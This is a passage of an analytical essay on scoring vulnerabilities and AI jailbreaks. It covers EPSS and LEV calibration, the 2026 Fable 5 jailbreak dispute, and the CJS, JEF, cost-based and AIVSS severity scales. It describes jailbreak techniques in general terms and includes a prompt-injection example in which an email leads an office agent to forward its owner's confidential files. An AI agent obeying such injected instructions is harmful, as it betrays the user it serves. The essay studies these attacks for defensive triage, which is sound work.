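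These two forecasters have Brier scores of 0.0138 and 0.0090. When events are rare, almost any forecaster who gives low probabilities scores close to zero, so a low score means little by itself. Jacobs and colleagues report a score of 0.0162 for version 3 and call it "objectively very low". Attackers tried about 4% of flaws in the test month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. Version 3's score is roughly 60% lower, which is a substantial improvement.

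The calibration plot also follows the diagonal closely. But most flaws have very low scores, and a plot that runs from 0% to 100% can't show whether flaws with a score of 0.1% have a true probability of 0.1% or 0.5%.

### Tests by outsiders

Those calibration results come from EPSS's own developers. Outside researchers have mainly tested whether EPSS ranks flaws well or gives early warning. Neither kind of test shows whether flaws given a 10% chance of exploitation are exploited about 10% of the time.

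Martinuz and Ceravolo tested version 4 on newly published flaws. They reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% under each system, and counted how many of those entered KEV over the next 180 days. Among flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, 40 later entered KEV. Selecting by EPSS caught 16 of them, selecting by CVSS caught five, and selecting at random would have caught two.

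The result for CVSS depended heavily on how the researchers broke ties, because 1,678 of its 1,919 places went to flaws from a larger group that all scored 9.8. Even with the best possible choice among these, CVSS would have found only nine. For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, CVSS found four of 11 and EPSS found three, but CVSS could have found anywhere from one to five with different tie-breaking. Eleven cases are too few to show which system is better.

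EPSS did much worse here than in its developers' tests, where about the same effort found three-quarters of attacked flaws, but the tests measure different things. The developers include old flaws that attackers try constantly, while Martinuz and Ceravolo left out any flaw that was already in KEV by day 30. This excluded 92 flaws from the 2025 group, more than twice as many as entered KEV later. KEV also misses many attacks, so some of the picks that counted as false alarms for EPSS were probably correct. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and only 12 of them were in KEV.

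Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the flaws that entered KEV had ever scored above 50% on EPSS beforehand, and concluded that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation. But a calibrated forecaster could get the same result. If 10,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of being exploited, attackers will exploit about 100 of them, and none will have scored above 50%. The finding does show that an organisation that waits for a score above 50% will usually act too late.

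Relying on any fixed threshold is risky. The 8.8% threshold identified 82% of exploited flaws in the version 3 paper, but only 48.89% in a test on 28,377 flaws cited in *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026). Scores can also shift when the developers update the model, as *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) notes, so a threshold chosen for one version may select quite different flaws under the next.

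### Attacks that EPSS misses

Sensors detect only the attacks they are programmed to recognise. Most monitor the public edge of networks, so they are poor at detecting attacks on cars, medical devices or factory equipment, or attacks from inside a network. Jacobs and colleagues mention a flaw in the remote keys of certain cars, which their data would be unlikely to show even if thieves used it regularly. EPSS would then rate such flaws as unlikely to be exploited, because the attacks would be missing from its training data. The sensors also can't distinguish criminals from researchers scanning the internet, although Jacobs and colleagues think researchers account for little of the activity.

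Some EPSS scores rise too late. *FORGE* (2026) cites two studies, by Parla and by Gordeychik, which found that EPSS scores are often low or missing when a flaw enters KEV. Koscinski and colleagues found that 22.4% of the KEV flaws they examined had no earlier score. Garrity found that 23.4% of the flaws newly exploited in early 2026 were attacked on or before the day they were published. EPSS covers only published flaws, so even a perfect version couldn't have warned anyone about these.

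For other flaws, it is hard to tell whether the score rose before the attacks began. The flaw whose score rose from 3.5% to 63.8% entered KEV about two months later. The rise may not have been a forecast, because the KEV date is only when CISA listed the flaw, and attacks may have started before the score rose.

Published exploit code is also becoming a less reliable clue. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,000 exploits for flaws with 2025 identifiers and reports that much of the AI-generated code among them doesn't work or is fake. *FORGE* objects that EPSS never checks whether published code works. EPSS version 5 has a better classifier for exploit code, which may help.

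Finally, EPSS scores don't account for the user's own systems. A score of 90% means that someone will very probably try to exploit the flaw somewhere, even if the organisation reading the score doesn't use the product. Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining scores to find the chance that attackers exploit at least one of a computer's flaws. For 100 flaws at 1% each, assuming independence, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But that is the chance that attackers try at least one of those flaws on some machine somewhere in the world, and the chance that they attack this computer could be far lower.

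### Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities

EPSS looks ahead, but an organisation may also want to know whether attackers have already exploited a flaw without anyone listing it. In May 2025 Peter Mell of NIST, the US standards institute, and Jonathan Spring of CISA proposed a metric for this called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV). It combines a flaw's past EPSS scores, taken once every 30 days:

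LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A flaw that scored 5% in each of 12 successive periods has an LEV of 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. That is the chance of at least one attack over the year, though no single score would have attracted much attention. Mell and Spring suggested using LEV to estimate how many exploited flaws are missing from lists such as KEV.

LEV contains no new evidence of attacks, so any errors in EPSS carry over and accumulate. If the true probability in each period were 2.5% instead of 5%, the correct answer would be 26%. The formula also treats the periods as independent. If nobody has attacked a flaw for 11 months, attackers may have no use for it, in which case the twelfth month adds less risk than the formula assumes. Mell and Spring acknowledged that they didn't know LEV's margin of error.

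### The exploited share in 2026

More than 100,000 new security flaws received identifiers between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to VulnCheck figures reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). VulnCheck thinks researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Newly exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of newly published ones, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Of the 1,061 flaws that AI helped to discover, 14 (1.3%) were exploited, about the same rate as for other flaws.

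Many of the 495 flaws were published in earlier years, and attackers will exploit some of the 2026 flaws later, so the 1.4% is not the share of new flaws that attackers exploit. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 (roughly 0.6%) were known to be exploited within 31 days. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, partly because more organisations can now issue identifiers, which increases the number of published flaws even if attacks don't change.

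The numbers also depend on what counts as exploitation:

| Source | What it counts | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical Security | Flaws of any age with an attempt logged by sensors | About 12,000 a month (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | Flaws newly listed in any of several catalogues | 674 in eight months of 2026 |
| Garrity | Flaws newly added to VulnCheck's catalogue | 495 in six months of 2026 |
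| Google | Flaws disclosed and exploited in the same period | 141 in eight months of 2026 |

(The Google figure comes from Greig (2026), in *Google*.) The same forecast could be well calibrated against the first row and far too high against the last, so forecasters will have to agree on what to count before they forecast the misuse of jailbreaks.

### What a forecast for jailbreaks would need

The event whose probability is estimated could be an attempt to use the jailbreak, an answer that the safeguards should have blocked, or actual harm. Attempts are the easiest to count, but many would come from researchers and curious users. Harm matters most, but it is rare and usually happens where the developer can't see it. A reasonable compromise might be to estimate the probability that at least one user who isn't a known tester gets a seriously dangerous answer with the technique. Anthropic's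 draft jailbreak scale rates how easily someone could obtain a technique, which is relevant to this probability, but a rating can't be checked against what later happens the way a probability can.

Someone also has to decide when two prompts are the same jailbreak. A jailbreak can be reworded, translated or combined with another, whereas a software flaw has a public identifier and usually sits in a particular piece of code. If each variant counted separately, a developer could have a thousand "unused" jailbreaks that are all versions of one popular technique.

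The time window should match the decisions that depend on it. Thirty days suits monthly patching, but a developer deciding whether to restrict a model this week might need a forecast for seven days. Fixes make it harder to tell whether a forecast was right. If a developer forecasts that a jailbreak will be misused within seven days, blocks it on day three, and nobody misuses it by day seven, the forecast may have been wrong or the fix may have worked. EPSS mostly avoids this problem because its sensors record attempts to exploit a flaw even on machines that don't have it. A developer could likewise keep logging attempts to use a jailbreak after blocking it, and forecast attempts as well as successes.

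Misuse records would have to cover several labs, because an attacker blocked by one model can try the same technique on another. Such sharing is possible, since EPSS's partners already contribute private attack data and the public gets the scores. But their data comes from attacks on decoys and customers' networks, while AI developers would be sharing information about what people typed into a chatbot. Developers could share only the technique, the date and the type of harm. Nobody could log the use of jailbreaks on downloaded models, so the records would miss some of the most determined attackers.

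Testing or training a forecasting model also requires enough cases. Suppose a model gives each of 100 jailbreaks a 1% chance of serious misuse. Even if the forecasts are right, there is a 37% chance that nobody misuses any of them, so seeing no misuse wouldn't show whether the true chance was 1% or zero. With 1,000 jailbreaks, the expected number misused is ten, but anything from five to 16 would be unsurprising. That is enough to notice if the forecasts are wrong by a factor of three, but far too few to train a model with hundreds of inputs. The training data for version 3 of EPSS included more than 12,000 attacked flaws.

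### Substitutes for misuse records

Until such records exist, developers have three partial substitutes. The first is reports of misuse, such as the accounts of Russian cybercriminals using jailbreaks. These show which kinds of misuse happen in practice, and developers should give higher priority to a technique that appears in one. But developers can't use them to calculate how often jailbreaks are misused, because the reports rarely include the number that nobody misused.

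Developers can also measure how much time, skill or money an attacker needs to jailbreak a model. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Measurements like this are repeatable and don't require anyone to be harmed first. Fewer people will probably attempt a jailbreak that takes seven hours than one that takes ten minutes, but nobody knows whether it is half as many or a hundredth. The effect also depends on the attacker's alternatives. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic reproduced the results of Amazon's Fable 5 jailbreak with several less capable models. If those models are easier to use, the difficulty of jailbreaking Fable 5 has little effect on how many attacks happen.

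Expert forecasts can cover events with no record. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts are useful for planning because they show how much the experts think such AI would raise the risk, but they are almost impossible to check. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the lower figure is right and 86% if the higher one is. It would take about 250 years without one to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

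The Brier score doesn't help with probabilities this small. If the true probability is one in 1,000 and a forecaster says one in a million, the error raises their expected score by only about 0.000001. Forecasters can build a good record on common events, such as whether a jailbreak will appear on a public forum within a month, and it makes sense to trust forecasters with such a record more than those without one. But someone who can tell 20% from 40% may be unable to tell one in a thousand from one in a million.

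A developer could break the forecast into steps and measure the early ones. Suppose that 20% of comparable jailbreaks spread publicly within a month, and that in 5% of those cases someone uses the technique to ask for help with a weapon. Both figures could come from logs. Experts might put the chance that such a request leads to mass deaths anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100. Multiplying the three numbers puts the chance that a jailbreak leads to mass deaths this way between one in a million and one in 10,000. Better logs would improve the first two numbers, but the third would still leave the result uncertain by a factor of 100. The developer can use the first two to decide which of several equally dangerous jailbreaks to fix first, since the third is roughly the same for all of them.

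## Scoring a jailbreak or an agent vulnerability

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a single jailbreak report. Companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for such reports, and other organisations have built their own. These scales measure different things, so the same report can score high on one and close to zero on another.

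### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

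*Fable's return and fallout* reports that the government cited national security. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls, according to a headline cited in *Fable 5 is back* (2026). After the dispute ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked closely with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

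Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials what Amazon's researchers had obtained from the model, according to Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)*. The page is anonymous and carries a warning that much of the story rests on hearsay. If this account is right, Amazon's findings reached cabinet level although no one had agreed how severe they were.

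Anthropic maintains that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. It tried the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also spotted the software vulnerabilities in the report. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating one attack, and all eight other models that Anthropic lists could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

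These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic may have seen no reason to rush a fix for a minor jailbreak, then trained a new classifier after the government acted.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report were not special. But the company had a strong interest in that result, and five of the eight models were its own. Anthropic also doesn't report how many attempts each model needed. The outputs in one report are only a sample of what a technique can do, and officials could reasonably have worried that a method that worked for routine flaws would also work for more serious ones.

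CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated the safeguards before and after the fix. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the new classifier's success rate of over 99% against the reported technique, but Anthropic's post doesn't attribute that figure to CAISI. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

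### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale shortly after Fable 5 returned. It covers only help with cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon has no CJS level. A scorer rates each jailbreak on four axes, which Anthropic describes roughly as follows:

| Axis | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
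| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Public tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work for? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
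| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, mentions a middle level of discoverability for techniques that testers could find with standard effort.

The capability gain axis depends on how much the output would help someone who already knows about cyberattacks, while the ease of weaponization axis depends on how much the attacker needs to know about prompting a language model. If a jailbreak produces 50 possible attacks and only three work, its capability gain is lower, because the attacker needs expert judgement to pick out the three.

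The scorer adds the four scores, and the total determines a level of None, Low, Medium, High or Critical. Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is None. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the total is too low for the danger, but they may not lower it. For example, Mitchell rates a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack as Critical, and a harmless database example like those in common tutorials as None.

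The Amazon report would presumably have been rated None if other tools could do everything the jailbreak did. But Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon during the suspension, so nobody could have scored the first axis with much confidence on 12 June. Both sides could have used the scale to decide which test to run, but they would not have had the result that day.

Anthropic also wrote the scale just after arguing that other models could do what Fable 5 had done, and the rule that scoring stops at zero makes that argument decisive. That is a reason to check the rule carefully, but I think the rule is sensible because, without it, a widely shared prompt that produces textbook examples would earn points for being broad, easy and public, even though it helps nobody attack anything.

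The rule could also save reviewers a lot of time. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching dangerous ones. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin gives testers more blocks on harmless requests to get past, so it probably leads to more reports of jailbreaks that are real but trivial.

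No axis records whether anyone is already using the jailbreak to cause harm, though this should matter a great deal. Anthropic promises to start deploying mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, and its example is one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. Yet a technique known only to one criminal group would score low on discoverability. Reviewers could raise the level by hand, but a separate yes-or-no question about misuse, like CISA's question about KEV, would be harder to overlook.

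### Adding the axes

CJS adds up ranked categories, which SSVC's designers criticised in CVSS. Adding is easier to justify in CJS than in CVSS because the CJS levels are meant to be exponential. If each step on any axis triples the expected harm, for example, adding steps multiplies their effects. This makes sense if the harm depends on how bad each attack is, how many kinds of attack are possible and how many people can carry them out. The stop at zero also fits, since anything multiplied by zero is zero.

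The sum misleads if a step on one axis matters more than a step on another. Take two invented jailbreaks:

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Jailbreak B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If every step triples the harm, A and B are both 3⁴ = 81 times as harmful as a jailbreak at the bottom of the scale, so they deserve the same level. But if each step of capability gain multiplies the harm by ten and the other steps still triple it, A scores 10⁴ = 10,000 and B scores 10 × 3³ = 270. A is then about 37 times as harmful as B, even though their steps add up to the same total.

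Nobody has measured these factors. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests it chose the steps by judgement. The draft lets reviewers raise the level when a single output is severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. This would raise A's level, but only if the reviewer noticed how severe its output was. A firmer rule would set a minimum level for any jailbreak with the top score for capability gain, whatever its other scores.

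Because the sum includes discoverability, paying bounties by CJS level would also reward reporters for publishing their techniques. A technique's discoverability score is zero if a trusted reporter keeps it secret and the maximum if the reporter posts it online. This is right for setting priorities, because a public technique is more urgent. But a developer that wants to reward careful reporters should base bounties only on capability gain and breadth, which don't depend on the reporter's discretion.

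### A baseline that moves with public tools

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but scores zero today, because the baseline moves over time. If the baseline were frozen at some date, almost everything an ordinary model can do would eventually look like a large gain. A frozen baseline would also discourage developers from unblocking useful work. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find the vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, so that defenders can fix them.

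The hard part is deciding which tools belong in the baseline. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several leading developers, called baselining an open question that might benefit from shared practices. Anthropic includes scanners, public attack software and comparable resources, as well as weaker AI models. It is less clear whether the baseline covers only what another model does normally or also what it does after a jailbreak.

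Suppose five developers each sell a model that will help write the same dangerous malware after a jailbreak, and no other tool can. If other jailbroken models count as alternatives already available to attackers, each developer can score its own report zero because the other four models would give the same help. If all five then leave the problem unfixed, attackers can still use any of the five models, whereas they would have had none if every developer had fixed it.

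Each developer's score would still be correct in a narrow sense, since fixing one model while four others remain vulnerable prevents little harm. But five such scores don't show that the problem is harmless. A coordinator such as CERT/CC, which can contact all five developers, could use a different baseline that counts only the tools that would remain if everyone fixed what they could. That baseline would include scanners and models that people have already downloaded, but not the other four developers' hosted models. Each developer could then rate the report None while the coordinator rates it Critical.

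A moving baseline can also make a worsening situation look better. If attackers get a powerful new tool from somewhere else, the level of a jailbreak that offers the same help drops to zero, even though attacks may be more common than before. The level measures only how much this one jailbreak adds to the danger, so someone else has to track the total.

### Raising a level but never lowering it

Anthropic's ban on lowering a level guards against commercial pressure, but it also prevents the correction of levels that were set too high. Taken literally, it also conflicts with the moving baseline. A jailbreak's level can't fall below its initial score, yet in the Log4Shell example the level falls to None as tools improve. Anthropic may intend a later calculation to replace the earlier one. If so, the draft should make this explicit, because the first score often rests on little information.

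On 12 June, a cautious scorer who didn't know what other models could do might have given the Amazon report a 3 for capability gain. Two weeks later, the comparison with other models would have justified a 0. If the first score were a permanent floor, the report would have stayed several levels too high.

New evidence should probably be allowed to change the score on any axis in either direction, with the ban applying only to discretionary changes. A developer could still look for evidence that favors a lower score, so a reduction should depend on a test that outsiders can repeat. Anthropic's comparison nearly meets this standard because it names the models. Publishing the prompts might reveal the technique, but the developer could share them with a government tester or a rival company.

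### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a jailbreak scale of its own. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

Ferreira's summary includes no equivalent of discoverability. A scale without that axis would be closer to a pure measure of severity, because a jailbreak's level wouldn't change when somebody posted the technique online. Users would have to estimate the likelihood of misuse separately, which is more work, but they could then see whether a report is urgent because the harm would be grave or because the technique is spreading.

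Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, according to the news items in Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. That gives the proposal broader backing than the draft Anthropic was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. But Forum membership doesn't commit a company to publishing scores or acting on them.

Resilient Cyber had warned in the summer that a scale owned by the companies it grades would have a credibility problem. The author preferred an independent owner, such as OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. The author discloses being a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project, but the concern is valid regardless. The author also feared that every lab and regulator would invent its own scale. A common industry scale reduces that risk, even if an independent body would be a better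 owner.

### A score based on reach

0DIN, a programme run by Mozilla that pays researchers for flaws in AI models, scores jailbreaks in a quite different way. Its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) uses this formula:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The first two reflect how many vendors and models the technique works on, and the third reflects how many forbidden subjects it works for. The fourth, fidelity, is how much of the forbidden content the model produces. A technique that gets 0.6 for vendors, 0.5 for models, 0.5 for subjects and 0.8 for fidelity scores 10 × (0.15 + 0.075 + 0.15 + 0.24) = 6.15.

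No term in the formula measures harm, although 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* says the score is meant to rank techniques partly by the "dangerousness of resulting outputs". 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* lists seven tests of fidelity: two on illegal drugs, two on a nerve agent and anthrax, one on misuse of gene editing, and two on copyright, including the reproduction of Harry Potter.

Suppose one technique makes a model recite Harry Potter with 95% fidelity, and another makes it give instructions for a nerve agent with 70% fidelity. If the two are equal on the other terms, the Harry Potter technique scores 10 × 0.30 × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.75 points higher, even though few people would fix it first.

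0DIN could solve this by multiplying fidelity by a weight for the subject. The weights would be controversial, but leaving them out gives every subject the same weight. Fidelity scores may also miss errors. The anthrax test, for example, checks for expected content and numerical details, so a fluent answer with serious mistakes might still score well. CJS avoids this in principle because its criterion is whether the output would help an expert, although a person has to judge that.

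The formula is better suited to 0DIN's own purpose of deciding whether a submission qualifies for a bounty and how it ranks against others. 0DIN requires a fidelity of at least 70%, which researchers can check before submitting. Two people who run the same tests should get nearly the same score. This is an advantage over CJS, where two scorers might easily disagree about whether a jailbreak "significantly accelerates" experts.

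Reach gets 40% of the weight. This is useful to a coordinator that has to warn many companies, but it can push the most dangerous findings down the list. A jailbreak that works only on the world's most capable model might get 0.2 for vendors and 0.1 for models. It would score 6.65 even with full marks for subjects and fidelity, while a technique that works on every model and subject but extracts only half of the forbidden content would score 8.5.

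CJS and JEF can lead to opposite conclusions from the same fact. If a dozen other models will give the same answer, the jailbreak is less serious under CJS, because an attacker gains little from it. If the technique makes all of those models give the answer, the jailbreak is more serious under JEF, because a dozen models need fixing. Both approaches are reasonable, so a report should record whether the other models gave the answer freely or only after the same jailbreak.

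### What an attacker has to spend

Apostol Vassilev of NIST proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt, as Resilient Cyber explains. Developers will therefore always have jailbreaks to score. The proof doesn't show how hard the successful prompts are to find, which matters because a model that takes an expert a year to break is much safer than one that takes an afternoon.

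One way to measure that difference is in money. The safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

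Costs have some advantages over points. They don't depend on a committee's choice of weights, and $3,000 is ten times as much as $300, whereas a finding scored 8 isn't twice as bad as one scored 4 in any clear sense. A developer can also repeat the test after a fix to see how much the cost rose.

The cost of breaking a model measures the strength of its safeguards, not the severity of a particular jailbreak. Someone may spend $10,000 finding a technique and then post it online, where the next attacker can get it for almost nothing. Even if the technique stays private, an attacker who spends $300 on it and uses it for 100 attacks pays only $3 per attack. The initial cost matters most when techniques are hard to share and quickly stop working, so it makes sense to record how long a jailbreak keeps working as well as what it costs to find.

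How much a cost deters attackers also depends on what they hope to gain. A cost of $10,000 would put off most teenagers but very few criminal gangs that expect to extort a million dollars. It would hardly matter to a government's intelligence service.

Measuring capability gain in money could also make it less vague. Suppose an attacker could pay a freelance expert $5,000 to write a piece of malware, and a jailbroken model does equally good work for $300. The gain is then $4,700 per attack. As cheaper tools appear, the gain falls without anyone having to decide when a step on the scale has changed. But the method gives no figure for the cases that matter most, where a model can do something that no expert would do at any price.

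### Scoring flaws in agents

An AI agent is a model that can act, for example by running code, sending emails or changing files. Its flaws can harm the person using it. An attacker might send an office agent an email that makes it forward its owner's confidential files to a stranger. The attacker needs no dangerous knowledge from the model and may never prompt it directly, so a scale like CJS doesn't fit this kind of attack.

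Resilient Cyber criticises Anthropic's four axes for leaving out what a model is connected to, including the data it can reach and the actions it can take without approval. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to include these. It also covers problems other than jailbreaks, such as poisoned training data and agents that pursue the wrong goal.

AIVSS starts with a CVSS score and adds a second score for the agent. In version 0.5, which OWASP published in 2025, the formula was:

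AIVSS = (CVSS + agent score) / 2 × threat multiplier

To get the agent score, the user rates ten of the agent's features as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds up the ratings. The features include how freely the agent acts, which tools it can use, whether it keeps a memory and whether it works with other agents. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw and slightly lower if they aren't.

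Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0. In an agent that runs a company's servers with little supervision and scores 8 on the ten features, the flaw's AIVSS score is (6 + 8) / 2 = 7.0. In a simple chatbot that scores 1, it is (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5. Under the ordinary CVSS severity levels, those scores would make the flaw High in the agent and Low in the chatbot, which is the difference Resilient Cyber wants to see.

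Averaging can also understate a flaw's severity. A flaw that scores 9.8 on CVSS drops to (9.8 + 1) / 2 = 5.4, or Medium, in the simple chatbot. The average makes sense only if the attacker has to act through the agent. If the flaw lets an attacker take over the server that the chatbot runs on, the chatbot's own limits offer no protection.

AIVSS also shrinks the differences between flaws in the same agent. If an agent scores 7 on the ten features and has two flaws with CVSS scores of 9 and 5, their AIVSS scores are 8 and 6, so a gap of four points becomes two. The order stays the same because the agent score is identical for both. A team that runs only one agent therefore learns little from AIVSS about which flaw to fix first, unless it rates only the features that each flaw involves. AIVSS is more useful to a company with dozens of agents that share a flaw.

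Averaging the two scores does reduce crowding at the top of the scale. A Critical rating requires an average of at least 9.0, so the two scores must add up to at least 18, which only a severe flaw in a highly autonomous agent can reach.

OWASP's system had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026 and had incorporated SSVC's decision trees, according to Resilient Cyber. This is promising because trees work well for factual questions such as whether an agent can act without approval. The project's founding members include representatives of NIST, CISA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so they overlap somewhat with the people behind the industry scales.

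### One report under three systems

Suppose a trusted researcher privately reports a jailbreak of a coding agent. The jailbreak makes the agent find and exploit serious software flaws that no public tool can find. It works on two models from one developer, and the researcher needed months to discover it.

A simplified version of CJS might score each axis up to 4 points and rate a total of 1–4 as Low, 5–8 as Medium, 9–12 as High and 13–16 as Critical. (These cut-offs are invented for the example and are not Anthropic's.) The jailbreak might get 4 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 3 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 9, which is High. If the technique leaked, discoverability would rise to 4 and the total to 13, which is Critical.

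Under 0DIN's formula, the jailbreak might get 0.2 for vendors and 0.2 for models. None of the seven fidelity tests covers cyberattacks, so if the technique works for nothing else, subjects and fidelity are both zero and the total score is 10 × (0.05 + 0.03) = 0.8 out of 10. 0DIN would presumably have to add a test to score the report properly.

The AIVSS score depends on which systems' damage the scorer counts. CVSS was built to rate damage to the flawed system and to other systems that the attack reaches through it. The jailbroken agent is working normally and has lost no data, so a strict scorer might enter no impact, which gives a CVSS score of zero. With an agent score of 6.5, and assuming a threat multiplier of 1, AIVSS is then 3.25. A scorer who counts the damage to the software that the attacker then exploits might enter a CVSS score of 9.0 instead, which gives an AIVSS score of 7.75.

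| System | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| CJS (simplified) | High; Critical if it leaks | No public tool offers the same help |
| 0DIN's JEF | 0.8 out of 10 | Few models affected, and no test for cyberattacks |
| AIVSS 0.5 | 3.25 or 7.75 out of 10 | Scorers may or may not count harm to outsiders |

The email flaw in the office agent would give nearly the opposite result. The attacker gains files but no new skill, and the model produces no forbidden content, so there is little for CJS or JEF to measure. CVSS version 4 gives a score of 8.7 to a flaw that exposes all of a system's data over the network without help from the user. With the same agent score of 6.5, the AIVSS score is (8.7 + 6.5) / 2 = 7.6.

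A developer that receives both kinds of report should therefore first ask who would be harmed. If a jailbreak helps the user attack other people, capability gain matters most. If a flaw lets an outsider turn an agent against its own user, the agent's access and permissions matter more. To rank both reports in one queue, the developer needs a common measure, such as expected loss in money or lives, because there is no fixed way to compare a CJS level of High with an AIVSS score of 7.6.

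## Scoring evidence that a model has a dangerous capability

A jailbreak can only release abilities that the model already has, so scoring its severity depends on an earlier judgement of what the model can do. Developers usually make that judgement from tests they run before release, for example of whether the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon or could break into a well-defended network by itself.

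Evidence of a dangerous capability is a test result about a whole model. The harm is still hypothetical because nobody has misused the model, and often nobody outside the company has used it. A developer can block a jailbreak, but it can seldom remove a capability without damaging useful ones, so it has to add safeguards, protect the model from theft, restrict access or decide against a release. A developer tests only a handful of major models a year, so it doesn't have a long queue of these findings to prioritize, but one wrong score affects everyone who uses the model.

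### What the levels mean

Twelve developers have published policies for these decisions, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, finds that the policies share the idea of a capability threshold, a point at which an ability would pose severe risk and require new precautions. The three best-known policies now differ quite a lot:

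| Developer | Level | Meaning | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Could create new ways of causing severe harm | Safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Level | Significant risk, below the Critical Capability Level | Assessment and mitigation in proportion to the risk |
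| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | A threat that warrants the strictest governance | The most rigorous mitigations |
| Anthropic | Thresholds recommended to the whole industry | Abilities that would call for specified protections everywhere | Published risk reports, with provision for outside review |

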